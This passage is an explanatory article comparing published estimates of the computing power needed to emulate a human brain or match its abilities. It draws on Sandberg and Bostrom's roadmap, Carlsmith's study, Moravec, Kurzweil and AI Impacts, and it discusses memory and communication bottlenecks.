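# How much computation a whole brain emulation would need: competing estimates

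## What is being estimated, and how far the answers spread

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and so behaves as the original would. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. The basic plan is to scan a brain's structure in very fine detail, work out how each part responds to the signals it receives, and run the resulting model on a computer. Published estimates of how fast that computer would have to be range from about 10^12 arithmetic operations per second, which a single gaming graphics card exceeds, to about 10^28, which is far beyond any existing machine. The highest estimate is sixteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the lowest.

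Some of the spread comes from ignorance about the brain. Much of the rest arises because researchers have asked two different questions, and readers have compared the answers as if they addressed the same one.

### Copying a brain and matching what it can do

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where an emulator is a program that lets one computer run software written for another by imitating that machine's low-level functions. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, applied the term to brains. It defines a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking the internal dynamics that produce them.

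They also defined simulation and emulation formally. Suppose a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, which takes in the current state and any inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start grow until two copies diverge, so a model could not match a brain exactly over any length of time. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a weaker standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

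*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, draws this distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may learn to write in the diarist's style and repeat their opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, because the diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

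The definition leaves the level of detail open. An emulator for an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory and what the processor does with them, but not the voltages in the transistors. Nobody knows where the equivalent cut-off lies for brains. Modeling whole neurons as simple units might be enough, or the model might have to include parts of neurons, or molecules. Each finer level of detail requires much more computation.

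The other question is how much computing power would be enough to do what a brain can do, using any internal method. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith studied this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would suffice. The roboticist Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the technology researcher Eric Drexler have also estimated this. Their figures and Carlsmith's can be called "task-matching estimates", while figures for the computation needed to copy the brain's own mechanisms can be called "emulation estimates".

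The computation needed to emulate a mechanism is a poor guide to how much useful computing the mechanism does, and the two can differ enormously even for the same object. A commenter on the website of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared a microprocessor with a group of molecules. A chip from the early 2000s can perfectly emulate the Z80, a simple microprocessor of the 1970s. Emulating three large molecules and a couple of thousand of their neighbours in real time takes a powerful computer, though nobody would claim that the molecules do more useful computing than the Z80 did.

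### Neurons, synapses and spikes

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels along the neuron's output fibre, the axon, to junctions called synapses, where the signal passes to other neurons. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* rounds the number of neurons to 10^11, based on a physical count of between 60 and 100 billion.

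The number of synapses is much less certain. Most sources put it between 10^14 and 10^15. AI Impacts started from the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which has some 20 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 in all. The neocortex takes up about 80% of the brain's volume but uses only 44% of its energy. If the number of synapses scales with volume, the whole brain has about 1.3 times as many as the neocortex, and if it scales with energy use, about 2.3 times as many. That gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses for the whole brain. A widely cited higher figure, 7 × 10^14, seems to come from applying the neocortex's 7,000 synapses per neuron to every neuron in the brain. But most neurons are small cells in the cerebellum with a handful of synapses each, although a Purkinje cell, also in the cerebellum, can have 200,000.

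AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second for the average neuron. Laboratory recordings tend to give higher rates because electrodes pick up active cells and miss quiet ones. Around 90% of neurons appear to be too quiet to be detected, so recorded averages may be about ten times too high. A separate estimate comes from the brain's limited energy budget, since neurons use energy to pump ions back across their membranes after each spike. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015) uses this budget to estimate about 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, and a rate much above one per second looks unlikely.

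Most estimates leave out glia, the brain's other main class of cell, which are about as numerous as neurons. The usual reason is that glial signals unfold over seconds, far more slowly than spikes, and so should take little computation to model. That may be right, but Zanichelli and colleagues count glia among the features whose importance for a faithful emulation is poorly understood.

### Units and yardsticks

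The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. One floating point operation is an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The unit is less precise than it looks, because computers can store those numbers with more or fewer bits, and arithmetic is faster with fewer bits. A 64-bit number carries about sixteen significant digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values.

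Two current machines give a sense of scale. NVIDIA's Rubin, now in full production, is an AI accelerator (a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks). LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, ranks first in the November 2026 list of the world's fastest machines, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

| Machine | Precision | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| One Rubin accelerator | 64-bit | 3.3 × 10^13 |
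| One Rubin accelerator | 32-bit | 1.3 × 10^14 |
| One Rubin accelerator | 16-bit | 4 × 10^15 |
| One Rubin accelerator | 4-bit | 3.5 × 10^16 |
| LineShine | 64-bit | 2.2 × 10^18 |

The same chip is about a thousand times faster at 4-bit precision than at 64-bit, which is why R&D World warns against comparing headline numbers for AI hardware with those for supercomputers. LineShine's figure is its sustained speed on a standard test, about 80% of the theoretical peak listed by TOP500. The accelerator figures are the manufacturer's ratings, which real programs seldom reach.

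An estimate in FLOP/s also depends on an assumed running speed, normally real time, in which one second of brain activity takes one second to compute. Sandberg and Bostrom's definition of emulation allows for a difference in speed, so a machine that took a hundred seconds to compute each second of brain activity could still run an emulation if it had enough memory to hold the model.

### From a count of parts to a number of operations

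Most estimates have the same skeleton:

operations per second = number of parts × updates per part per second × operations per update

Emulating 10^14 synapses takes 10^14 FLOP/s if each synapse needs one update per second and each update takes one operation. If each synapse needs a thousand updates per second at ten operations each, the total is 10^18 FLOP/s. Neither set of inputs is absurd, and both describe the same brain. Because the estimate multiplies synapse count, update rate and operations per update, modest disagreements about each can produce a large disagreement about the total.

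AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* is a good worked example because it starts from the two counts already given. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer moves information along the links of a network. In the test, the computer searches a very large random network by following links outward from a starting point. AI Impacts treated the brain as such a network, with neurons as the nodes and synapses as the links, and counted one traversal each time a spike reaches a synapse.

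This approach is attractive because traffic is easier to count than computation. Spikes carry nearly all of the brain's long-distance messages, whereas nobody knows in detail what operations the brain performs. Moving data is also a major bottleneck for large computers. LineShine reaches 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s on the test that decides the TOP500 ranking, but only 2.2 × 10^16, one hundredth as much, on another test that depends heavily on fetching data from memory.

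The multiplication itself is short:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The top of the range is about 36 times the bottom. Nearly all of this spread comes from the firing rate, which varies by a factor of 20, while the synapse count varies by less than 2. If the rate of 0.16 from the energy budget held for the whole brain, the estimate would be 3 to 5 × 10^13 TEPS, close to the low end. In November 2014, the best machine on the Graph 500, the list that ranks computers by TEPS, reached 2.3 × 10^13, within the range.

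AI Impacts acknowledges that its estimate assumes a spike carries about as much information as one step in the computer's search, and that neurons with many synapses fire no more often than neurons with few. The estimate also ignores signalling inside neurons. The test networks average 32 links per node and the brain several thousand, but AI Impacts expects this difference to matter little because the work depends mainly on the total number of links. Read cautiously, the result is a lower bound on the communication a computer would need to run a model of the brain's connections and firing.

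The second step, converting TEPS to FLOP/s, is less reliable. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* compares the TEPS and FLOP/s ratings of the eight computers then at the top of the Graph 500. Some had used only part of their hardware in the TEPS test (one used just 6% of its processor cores), so AI Impacts scaled down their FLOP/s to match. The computers achieved between 1 and 2 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s, with a mean of 1.7 billion and a median of 1.9 billion. Dividing the brain's TEPS by that ratio gives roughly 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* cites the mean in its text but divides by the median in its footnote, which changes the result by only about a tenth.

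The conversion is valid only if such a ratio applies to brains. In the general formula, it means assuming between 500 and 600 floating point operations for every spike that arrives at a synapse. That number reflects how the designers of eight supercomputers in the early 2010s balanced arithmetic against wiring, not findings from neuroscience. The true number is higher if neurons do a lot of processing on each signal before they pass anything on, and far lower if a synapse does little more than add a number to a running total. AI Impacts did not investigate how similar the brain's ratio is likely to be to the supercomputers'. The traffic estimate is based on reasonable counts, but the FLOP/s figure is best taken as a rough guess.

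The converted estimate is in 64-bit operations, because the computers' FLOP/s ratings came from the TOP500, which tests 64-bit arithmetic. At that precision, the range corresponds to about 300 to 10,000 Rubin accelerators, or 0.4% to 15% of LineShine. If 4-bit arithmetic were good enough, one accelerator would be enough for the low end and ten for the high end.

### The published range

*Brain performance in FLOPS* is also the source of the 10^12 to 10^28 range, and it collects other people's estimates alongside the TEPS conversion. Drexler's is below 10^15 FLOP/s. Sandberg and Bostrom's are 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25, for three levels of detail that participants in their workshop thought most plausible. The page also reproduces a table of older estimates from their roadmap.

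AI Impacts says it has not investigated the question in detail or substantially reviewed the literature since 2015. It did not check the estimates in the older table, and says some of them "do not appear superficially credible". The range covers published estimates, including some that AI Impacts doubts, so it is not a confidence interval, and its midpoint, 10^20, is not a best guess.

The page describes its subject as the computing power needed to replicate the brain's "relevant activities", a phrase loose enough to cover both matching the brain's performance on tasks and emulating it. Drexler estimated the brain's basic functional capacity, while Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to copy its machinery. Because these are different quantities, Drexler's figure and their highest could both be right, even though they are ten orders of magnitude apart. Sandberg and Bostrom's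 own three figures span seven orders of magnitude because they assume different levels of detail for the same aim.

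## Estimates of what it takes to match a brain's abilities

Engineers who want a machine to do an organ's job rarely copy the organ cell by cell. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), gives the example of an artificial pancreas, which measures blood glucose and releases insulin to keep it in range without simulating pancreatic cells. If software can do the job of a piece of brain tissue without simulating its cells, the computation it uses gives a rough estimate of how much is needed to match that tissue's work. Task-matching estimates scale this figure up to the size of a whole brain. The best-known ones fall between 10^14 and 10^16 operations per second.

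### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, began with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Scientists understood its function better than that of most neural tissue, and roboticists had already written programs that did similar work. A human retina has about 100 million neurons. Its output leaves through the optic nerve, a cable of about a million fibres, each of which signals edges or movement in one small patch of the image. The retina processes about ten such images per second, and robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. So the cost of the retina's job is:

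1 million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec's estimate for the whole brain is 10^14 instructions per second. He counted computer instructions, not floating point operations, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the scaling.

Moravec offered two cross-checks on his estimate of 10^14 instructions per second. The first uses Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It ran at the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about a thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody has measured that fraction, so Deep Blue's win is compatible with many other estimates. The second check assumes that each of 10^14 synapses stores one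 byte, so the brain holds 10^14 bytes. Computers have usually had about one byte of memory for each instruction they can execute per second, which again gives 10^14 instructions per second, but that ratio comes from what computer buyers found convenient.

Moravec's estimate depends heavily on his choice to scale by volume. In an earlier estimate, which he recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he scaled by number of neurons and got 10^13. With the counts in his 1998 paper (10^8 neurons in the retina and 10^11 in the brain), the same method gives only 10^12. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle also scaled by number of neurons in *Brain limits*, and got 10^12 to 10^14 because he allowed for 10^10 to 10^12 neurons in the brain.

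Moravec's figure of 10^14 instructions per second was for efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. He did not think it would be enough to simulate individual neurons. It would give each of 10^11 neurons 1,000 instructions per second, which he called probably too few for a cell that can emit 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second.

### Kurzweil's two figures

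Kurzweil repeated the retina calculation using weight instead of volume. He put the retina's image-processing neurons at 0.02 grams and the brain at 75,000 times that, which again comes to about 10^14. He then added two estimates from other regions:

- The engineer Lloyd Watts built software that locates sounds by methods modelled on the auditory system, and estimated that doing this as well as a person takes 10^11 calculations per second. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so the whole brain comes to about 10^14.
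- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations per second, or 10,000 per neuron. For 10^11 neurons, that makes 10^15.

Kurzweil argued that the agreement between these estimates supports the approach. The agreement is some evidence for it, since finding edges and locating sounds are different tasks. But all three estimates assume that the computation required grows in proportion to the amount of tissue, and if that is wrong, none of them is reliable.

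His well-known figure of 10^16 is ten times the highest of the regional estimates. He added this safety margin because the study of brain regions was at an early stage. The margin made little difference to his forecasts, because he projected such fast hardware progress that even a thousandfold error would delay them by only about eight years.

Kurzweil gave a separate, higher figure for "uploading", which means capturing one person's knowledge, skills and personality. He thought this might require simulating individual neurons and their parts. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 1,000 connections each, and a reset time of five milliseconds, which allows each connection 200 transactions per second. That makes about 10^16 transactions per second. He allowed 1,000 calculations per transaction to capture complex interactions inside the neuron, which brings the total to 10^19 calculations per second.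 He called this an upper bound. The transaction rate is very high, since an average neuron fires only about once per second or less. At one spike per second, the total would be 10^17.

Kurzweil's 10^16 is a task-matching estimate and his 10^19 is an emulation estimate, but the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* treats them as two ends of one range, describing human brains as limited to between 10^16 and 10^19 calculations per second. He has since lowered the task-matching figure to 10^14, the same as Moravec's, according to *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a blogger's review of his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The reviewer adds that if 10^14 proves too little, Kurzweil expects computers to be able to simulate the protein activity in every neuron soon afterwards.

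### Carlsmith's count of the brain's signals

The most thorough task-matching study is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, which he called mechanistic, functional, limit and communication, to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do. He compared this to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in an existing one. The count may show that 100,000 bricks are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

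He gave most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to model the brain's signals. A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out much of the cell's chemistry.

The sum has two main parts, synapses and neurons. Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, and allowed 1 to 100 operations per spike. One operation is enough if a spike simply adds a fixed amount, the synapse's "weight", to the receiving neuron's voltage. The upper figure of 100 leaves room to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which takes 40 operations according to a published estimate. For each neuron, he allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s to compute when it fires.

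| | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 | 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 |
| Neurons | 10^11 × 100 = 10^13 | 10^11 × 1,000,000 = 10^17 |
| Total FLOP/s | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^17 |

Carlsmith rounds this to 10^13 to 10^17. In his estimate, neurons need as much computation as synapses, even though synapses are thousands of times more numerous. This is because he counts computation for a synapse only when a spike arrives, at most about once per second on average, but counts it for a neuron at every time step, often a thousand times per second or more.

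Carlsmith adds no separate compute for learning or for other kinds of signalling, such as signalling through diffusing chemicals or glia. He expects these to fit within the same range, partly because many of the processes are slow, though he considers learning a significant source of uncertainty.

The cost per neuron depends on how complicated a neuron's behaviour really is, and models differ enormously:

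| Model of when a neuron fires | Operations | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit from an artificial neural network | 1 per 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model, two equations that reproduce many firing patterns | 13 per ms | 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks ion flows across the membrane | 120 per 0.1 ms | 10^17 |
| Deep neural network fitted by Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) | 10^7 per ms | 10^21 |

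Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more detailed than necessary to match a brain's abilities. Simplified models do fairly well in the laboratory. One review found that they predicted 60% to 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal neurons, a common type in the cortex. But in those experiments, researchers injected current directly into the cell body, bypassing the dendrites, the branches where most signals arrive.

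The main worry is the dendrites, which can combine signals in complex ways before passing them on. Carlsmith replies that their tree shape limits the extra computation. A neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one non-linear step of 10 operations needs 1,010 operations. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own non-linear step, and a final step is added at the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. But this example counts an addition for every input at every time step. If additions are needed only when spikes arrive, they take very little computation, and the branches account for most of the total. A hundred branches at 10 operations each, updated every millisecond, would need 1,000,000 FLOP/s, which is as much as Carlsmith allows for the whole neuron.

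The best evidence for a much higher estimate comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. They needed seven layers to do it accurately, but a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough when they removed the effects of one type of receptor. Running the larger network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, or 2 × 10^21 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this estimate limited weight because it came from a single study, unpublished at the time, and a smaller network might predict the neuron equally well. He also points out that predicting a system can take far more computation than the system could usefully perform, as with a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't be used as one.

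The experts Carlsmith interviewed also disagreed. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thought very simple spiking models, or something like them, would be adequate. Stephen Larson, who works on OpenWorm, a project to simulate a worm with 302 neurons, thought this unlikely. Carlsmith warns that the way he found interviewees probably favoured people sympathetic to low estimates. Several interviewees said that opinions on the subject depend partly on gut feeling and training.

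### Is the visual system typical of the brain?

Carlsmith tested the functional method, which Moravec and Kurzweil had also used, with newer software. Besides detecting edges and movement, the retina anticipates motion, adapts to different light levels and signals when an expected stimulus fails to appear. Deep neural networks trained to predict the retina's output capture more of this behavior, but Carlsmith estimates that they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure.

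Scaling from the retina to the whole brain multiplies an estimate by 10^3 to 10^6, depending on whether the two are compared by neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy use. The result for the brain is 10^12 to 10^15 using Moravec's retina figure and 10^16 to 10^20 using the neural networks. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his study, Carlsmith (2020) treats the higher range as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low. Nobody has shown that networks of that size are necessary, and he is unsure how the computation they need would grow from the cells tested to a full retina.

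The retina may also be a poor sample because it is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience. Moravec addressed this in an essay for the online magazine Edge. He acknowledged that most of the brain is mysterious but said its neurons seem to work about as hard as those in the visual system, which is an impression rather than a measurement.

The visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes further, is closer to the rest of the brain. Here Carlsmith used EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts images into 1,000 categories at a cost of about 10^9 operations per image. At ten images per second, roughly the rate at which people can recognise them, that is 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that matching human recognition fully would take 100 times more, and that the job occupies 1% of the visual cortex, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain:

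10^10 × 100 ÷ (0.0001 to 0.001) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

The estimate ranges from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17, depending on how demanding the assumptions are. Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up". The program is fooled by altered images that would not fool a person, and the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning. Still, the calculation gives some reason to doubt very high estimates. Getting well above 10^17 requires assuming that the program does only a thousandth of the work of 1% of the primary visual cortex, which is itself only part of the visual cortex.

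Drexler made a broader comparison in 2019, which Carlsmith reviews. Drexler took systems for recognising images, recognising speech and translating text, and compared the computing power each used with the share of the brain that does similar work. In each case, a machine running at one petaFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) came out ahead of the brain by a factor of 10 to 1,000. Using three abilities makes the result less dependent on the peculiarities of vision. But engineers had already automated these abilities, and those they had not automated may need more computation per neuron. In response to a similar worry about neuron models, Carlsmith argues that researchers have had most success near the senses and muscles because signals there are easier to measure, which does not necessarily mean that the rest of the brain computes more.

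### Limits from energy and communication

The limit method asks how much computation the brain's energy supply could pay for. It relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Ordinary arithmetic erases information: a computer that adds 3 and 4 and keeps only the 7 can no longer tell which numbers it started with. At body temperature, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

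20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits erased per second

If each floating point operation erased a single bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could perform 7 × 10^21 of them per second. Carlsmith puts the limit at about 10^21 if each operation erases eight bits, and 10^19 if each erases as many as today's multiplier circuits do. Sandberg's 2016 limit is higher, at 1.6 × 10^22, because he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, less than half of what Landauer's formula gives at body temperature.

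This is an upper limit on what an ideal computer could do with ordinary arithmetic on 20 watts. Matching the brain could require more if the brain's own methods are less wasteful, which is possible in theory because a computation can be arranged to erase very few bits. Carlsmith nevertheless thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. Several experts were confident of this, and real neurons seem far from ideal. One study he cites estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the physical minimum.

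Carlsmith gave the communication method little attention and did not check its results. Paul Christiano, then one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, roughly estimated how much information the brain moves and judged it comparable to, or less than, what an NVIDIA V100 chip moves. If the ratio of computation to communication is the same in both, matching the brain would take 10^14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts' estimate of the brain's communication leads to a figure at least a hundred times higher.

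### What the 10^15 estimate covers

Taking the methods together, Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough, with a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. These are personal judgements, and someone could accept both and still think there is a serious chance that 10^18 is needed. He finds the arguments for a requirement below his mechanistic range stronger than those for one above it, because neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may be wasteful, and because evolution could not redesign the brain from scratch.

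Hardware has already passed 10^15 FLOP/s. In 2020, Carlsmith's example of an available chip was the V100, which cost about $10,000 and reached about 10^14 FLOP/s. A single Rubin accelerator is rated above 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and Carlsmith guessed that 8 bits would be adequate for modelling synapses. But his estimate also assumes enough memory, enough bandwidth to keep the processors busy, and the right software. It leaves out the computation needed to train that software.

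Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 is an estimate for matching the brain's performance, not for emulating the brain, although the mechanistic method counts neurons and synapses much as an emulation estimate would. He includes the details of neurons and synapses only as far as he thinks they affect performance, and the final system need not share them. He also sets aside whether the system would be conscious or would continue a particular person's identity.

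## Estimates of what it takes to copy a brain's mechanisms

The estimated computation for copying a brain's mechanisms depends far more on which details are kept than on uncertainty about the number of neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap therefore lists eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum states, and estimates the computation for eight of them instead of giving a single figure.

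They add that the right level may depend on the purpose of the emulation and may differ between parts of the same brain. They again compare this with emulating old computers. An emulator can get a sum right without repeating every call the original operating system made, but it may need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect.

### The Roadmap's levels

Sandberg and Bostrom did the usual multiplication at each level and also estimated the memory needed to hold the model. A terabyte is 10^12 bytes and a petabyte is 10^15.

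| Level | Parts to update | Operations per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations of neurons | 10^13 connections | 1 | 100 | 10^15 | 50 terabytes |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10^15 connections | 10 | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8 petabytes |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10 petabytes |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^18 concentrations | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1,000 petabytes |
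| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 1,000 | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3 × 10^11 petabytes |

Level 3 treats about a thousand neurons as one unit with a smoothly varying level of activity, so it doesn't represent individual spikes. Level 4 is a spiking neural network, in which every neuron is a separate unit that sends spikes through its own synapses. Level 5 divides each neuron into about 10,000 compartments, each with one voltage and a handful of other changing quantities. Level 6 uses ten times as many compartments and also tracks the concentrations of a hundred metabolites, the small molecules that cells build and break down, in each one.

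Levels 7 to 9 add proteins, the states of protein complexes and their locations, raising the total from 10^26 to 10^30. Level 10 tracks each molecule in steps of a millionth of a billionth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues consider such a model unrealistic even for a single neuron. Molecular simulations typically cover less than a millionth of a second, while the processes that matter to a neuron, such as the opening of an ion channel, often take milliseconds or longer.

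The workshop had only about fifteen participants, who favoured levels 4 to 6. This was their opinion, since no experiment had settled the matter.

The roadmap's inputs for the spiking network multiply to 10^19, not the printed 10^18. With the lower synapse count given earlier, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, the same method gives 2 to 3 × 10^18, which is closer to the printed answer than to the correct product of the roadmap's inputs.

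An appendix gives a second estimate for neurons divided into compartments, of only 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It is based on 1,200 operations per compartment per second for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, but those equations take roughly 1,200 operations to simulate one millisecond. Correcting this raises the estimate to 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, about a tenth of the level 5 figure.

The appendix's memory figure has a much larger error. It is based on 14 bytes for each of 10^15 compartments, which comes to about 10^17 bits, but the appendix gives the total as 1.12 × 10^28 bits. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat the incorrect total as the top of the roadmap's storage range.

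Going from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the computation by 10,000 but increases the memory by only a quarter. The level 5 memory figure is too low, however, because it omits the record of which neurons connect to which, which takes up half the memory at level 4. Even so, Sandberg and Bostrom expected large computers to be able to hold a level 5 model in working memory within the foreseeable future, and thought running it in real time would be harder. Their totals exclude the body and its surroundings. Simulating a body with muscles would take about 10^14 FLOP/s and a convincing environment several times that, which is negligible compared with the computation needed for level 4.

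### Two reference models from 2025

Zanichelli and colleagues call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for the same reason, but they work through two specific models.

The simpler model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, each represented by a single voltage that rises with incoming signals and leaks back towards its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Simulating each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond. Each synapse produces a response that rises and then fades.

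The more complex model divides each neuron into five compartments and runs the Hodgkin-Huxley equations in each. Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of the processing in dendrites. The model's synapses also weaken or strengthen for short periods. Each synapse has a limited pool of resources that spikes use up and that refills over time.

The project's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), estimates that a human-scale simulation needs about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, but does not give separate figures for the two models. Its estimates for a mouse brain are 5 to 10 × 10^15 FLOP/s and 1 to 2 terabytes. The calculations assume 16-bit arithmetic. At that precision, 2,500 Rubin accelerators running at their rated speed would reach 10^19 FLOP/s.

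These figures are rough, and estimates differ even within the project. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), by the report's lead, allows 1 to 10 million operations per second for a neuron and its synapses. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, ten to a hundred times less than the website's figure.

Neither model includes the lasting changes in synapses that underlie learning, so an emulation built to either design could not form new memories. Both also omit glia and neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how neurons respond). Highly detailed neuron models may need hundreds of compartments instead of five, which would increase the computation proportionally. The estimates cover only running a finished model, not fitting its parameters to a real brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found the computation needed for fitting too variable to estimate.

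### Updating synapses by the clock or by the spike

Much of the computation in these models comes from updating synapses that are doing nothing. In time-driven updating, the computer recomputes every synapse at every time step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. In event-driven updating, it leaves a synapse alone until a spike arrives, then works out in one go how far the effect of earlier spikes has faded. For 10^14 synapses that each need 10 operations per update, the difference is large:

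time-driven: 10^14 × 10 operations × 10,000 steps per second = 10^19 FLOP/s

event-driven: 10^14 × 10 operations × 1 spike per second = 10^15 FLOP/s

The saving for a whole model is smaller, because the neurons need updating too. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons change continuously, so a program can't easily skip the time between spikes. At 1,200 operations per millisecond for each of a neuron's five compartments, 86 billion neurons need about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s however the program handles synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues still expect event-driven synapses to cut the total by two or more orders of magnitude.

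Most simulators don't yet work this way. Few software tools for GPUs, the chips that now do most large-scale computing, support event-driven operations. In a dense network with many spikes, tracking the events can also use up much of the saving.

Neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons, are event-driven by design. One of the largest machines built from them, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would have as many neurons as a human brain, but matching its synapses would take at least 1,400.

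### Why memory and wiring limit the speed

Since 2008, computers' processing speed has grown much faster than their ability to move data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years peak processing speed has tripled, while the speed at which chips fetch data from memory has grown 1.6-fold and the capacity of the links between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, that compounds to a 59,000-fold increase in processing speed, against 110-fold for memory access and 29-fold for links. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan, an American supercomputer completed in 2024, has 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but only 540 times the memory.

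This imbalance slows brain models badly because they do little arithmetic on each piece of data. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a brain simulator built for LineShine and gives the specifications of the machine's nodes, the individual computers that make it up. Each node can perform about 120 trillion operations per second and fetch about 8 trillion bytes per second from its fastest memory, or 15 operations for every byte. If a synapse takes up 8 bytes, as in the Roadmap, the node would have to perform 120 operations on each synapse to keep its processors busy. A simple synapse model needs between one and ten, so the processors would spend over 90% of their time waiting for data. In practice, the synapses that need updating are also scattered around the memory, which makes fetching them even slower.

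Spikes that travel between nodes cause a different problem, because network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes and the average message in CerebroSim is 357 bytes. Sent individually, messages of that size would use about 4% of a link's capacity. Each process also has to send its spikes to an average of about 19,000 others.

Feng and colleagues reduced the waste by bundling messages that were heading the same way. They also made use of the time real spikes take to travel along axons. The receiving neuron doesn't need the spike until that delay has passed, so the program can send it while other calculations are still running. This made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than it was with standard communication methods.

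Communication requirements are easy to miss in an estimate given only in FLOP/s. Michael Andregg, who founded the optical-computing company Fathom Radiant, has argued that brain emulation estimates often overlook them. He divides what an emulation needs into memory, links and processors.

### Three large simulations

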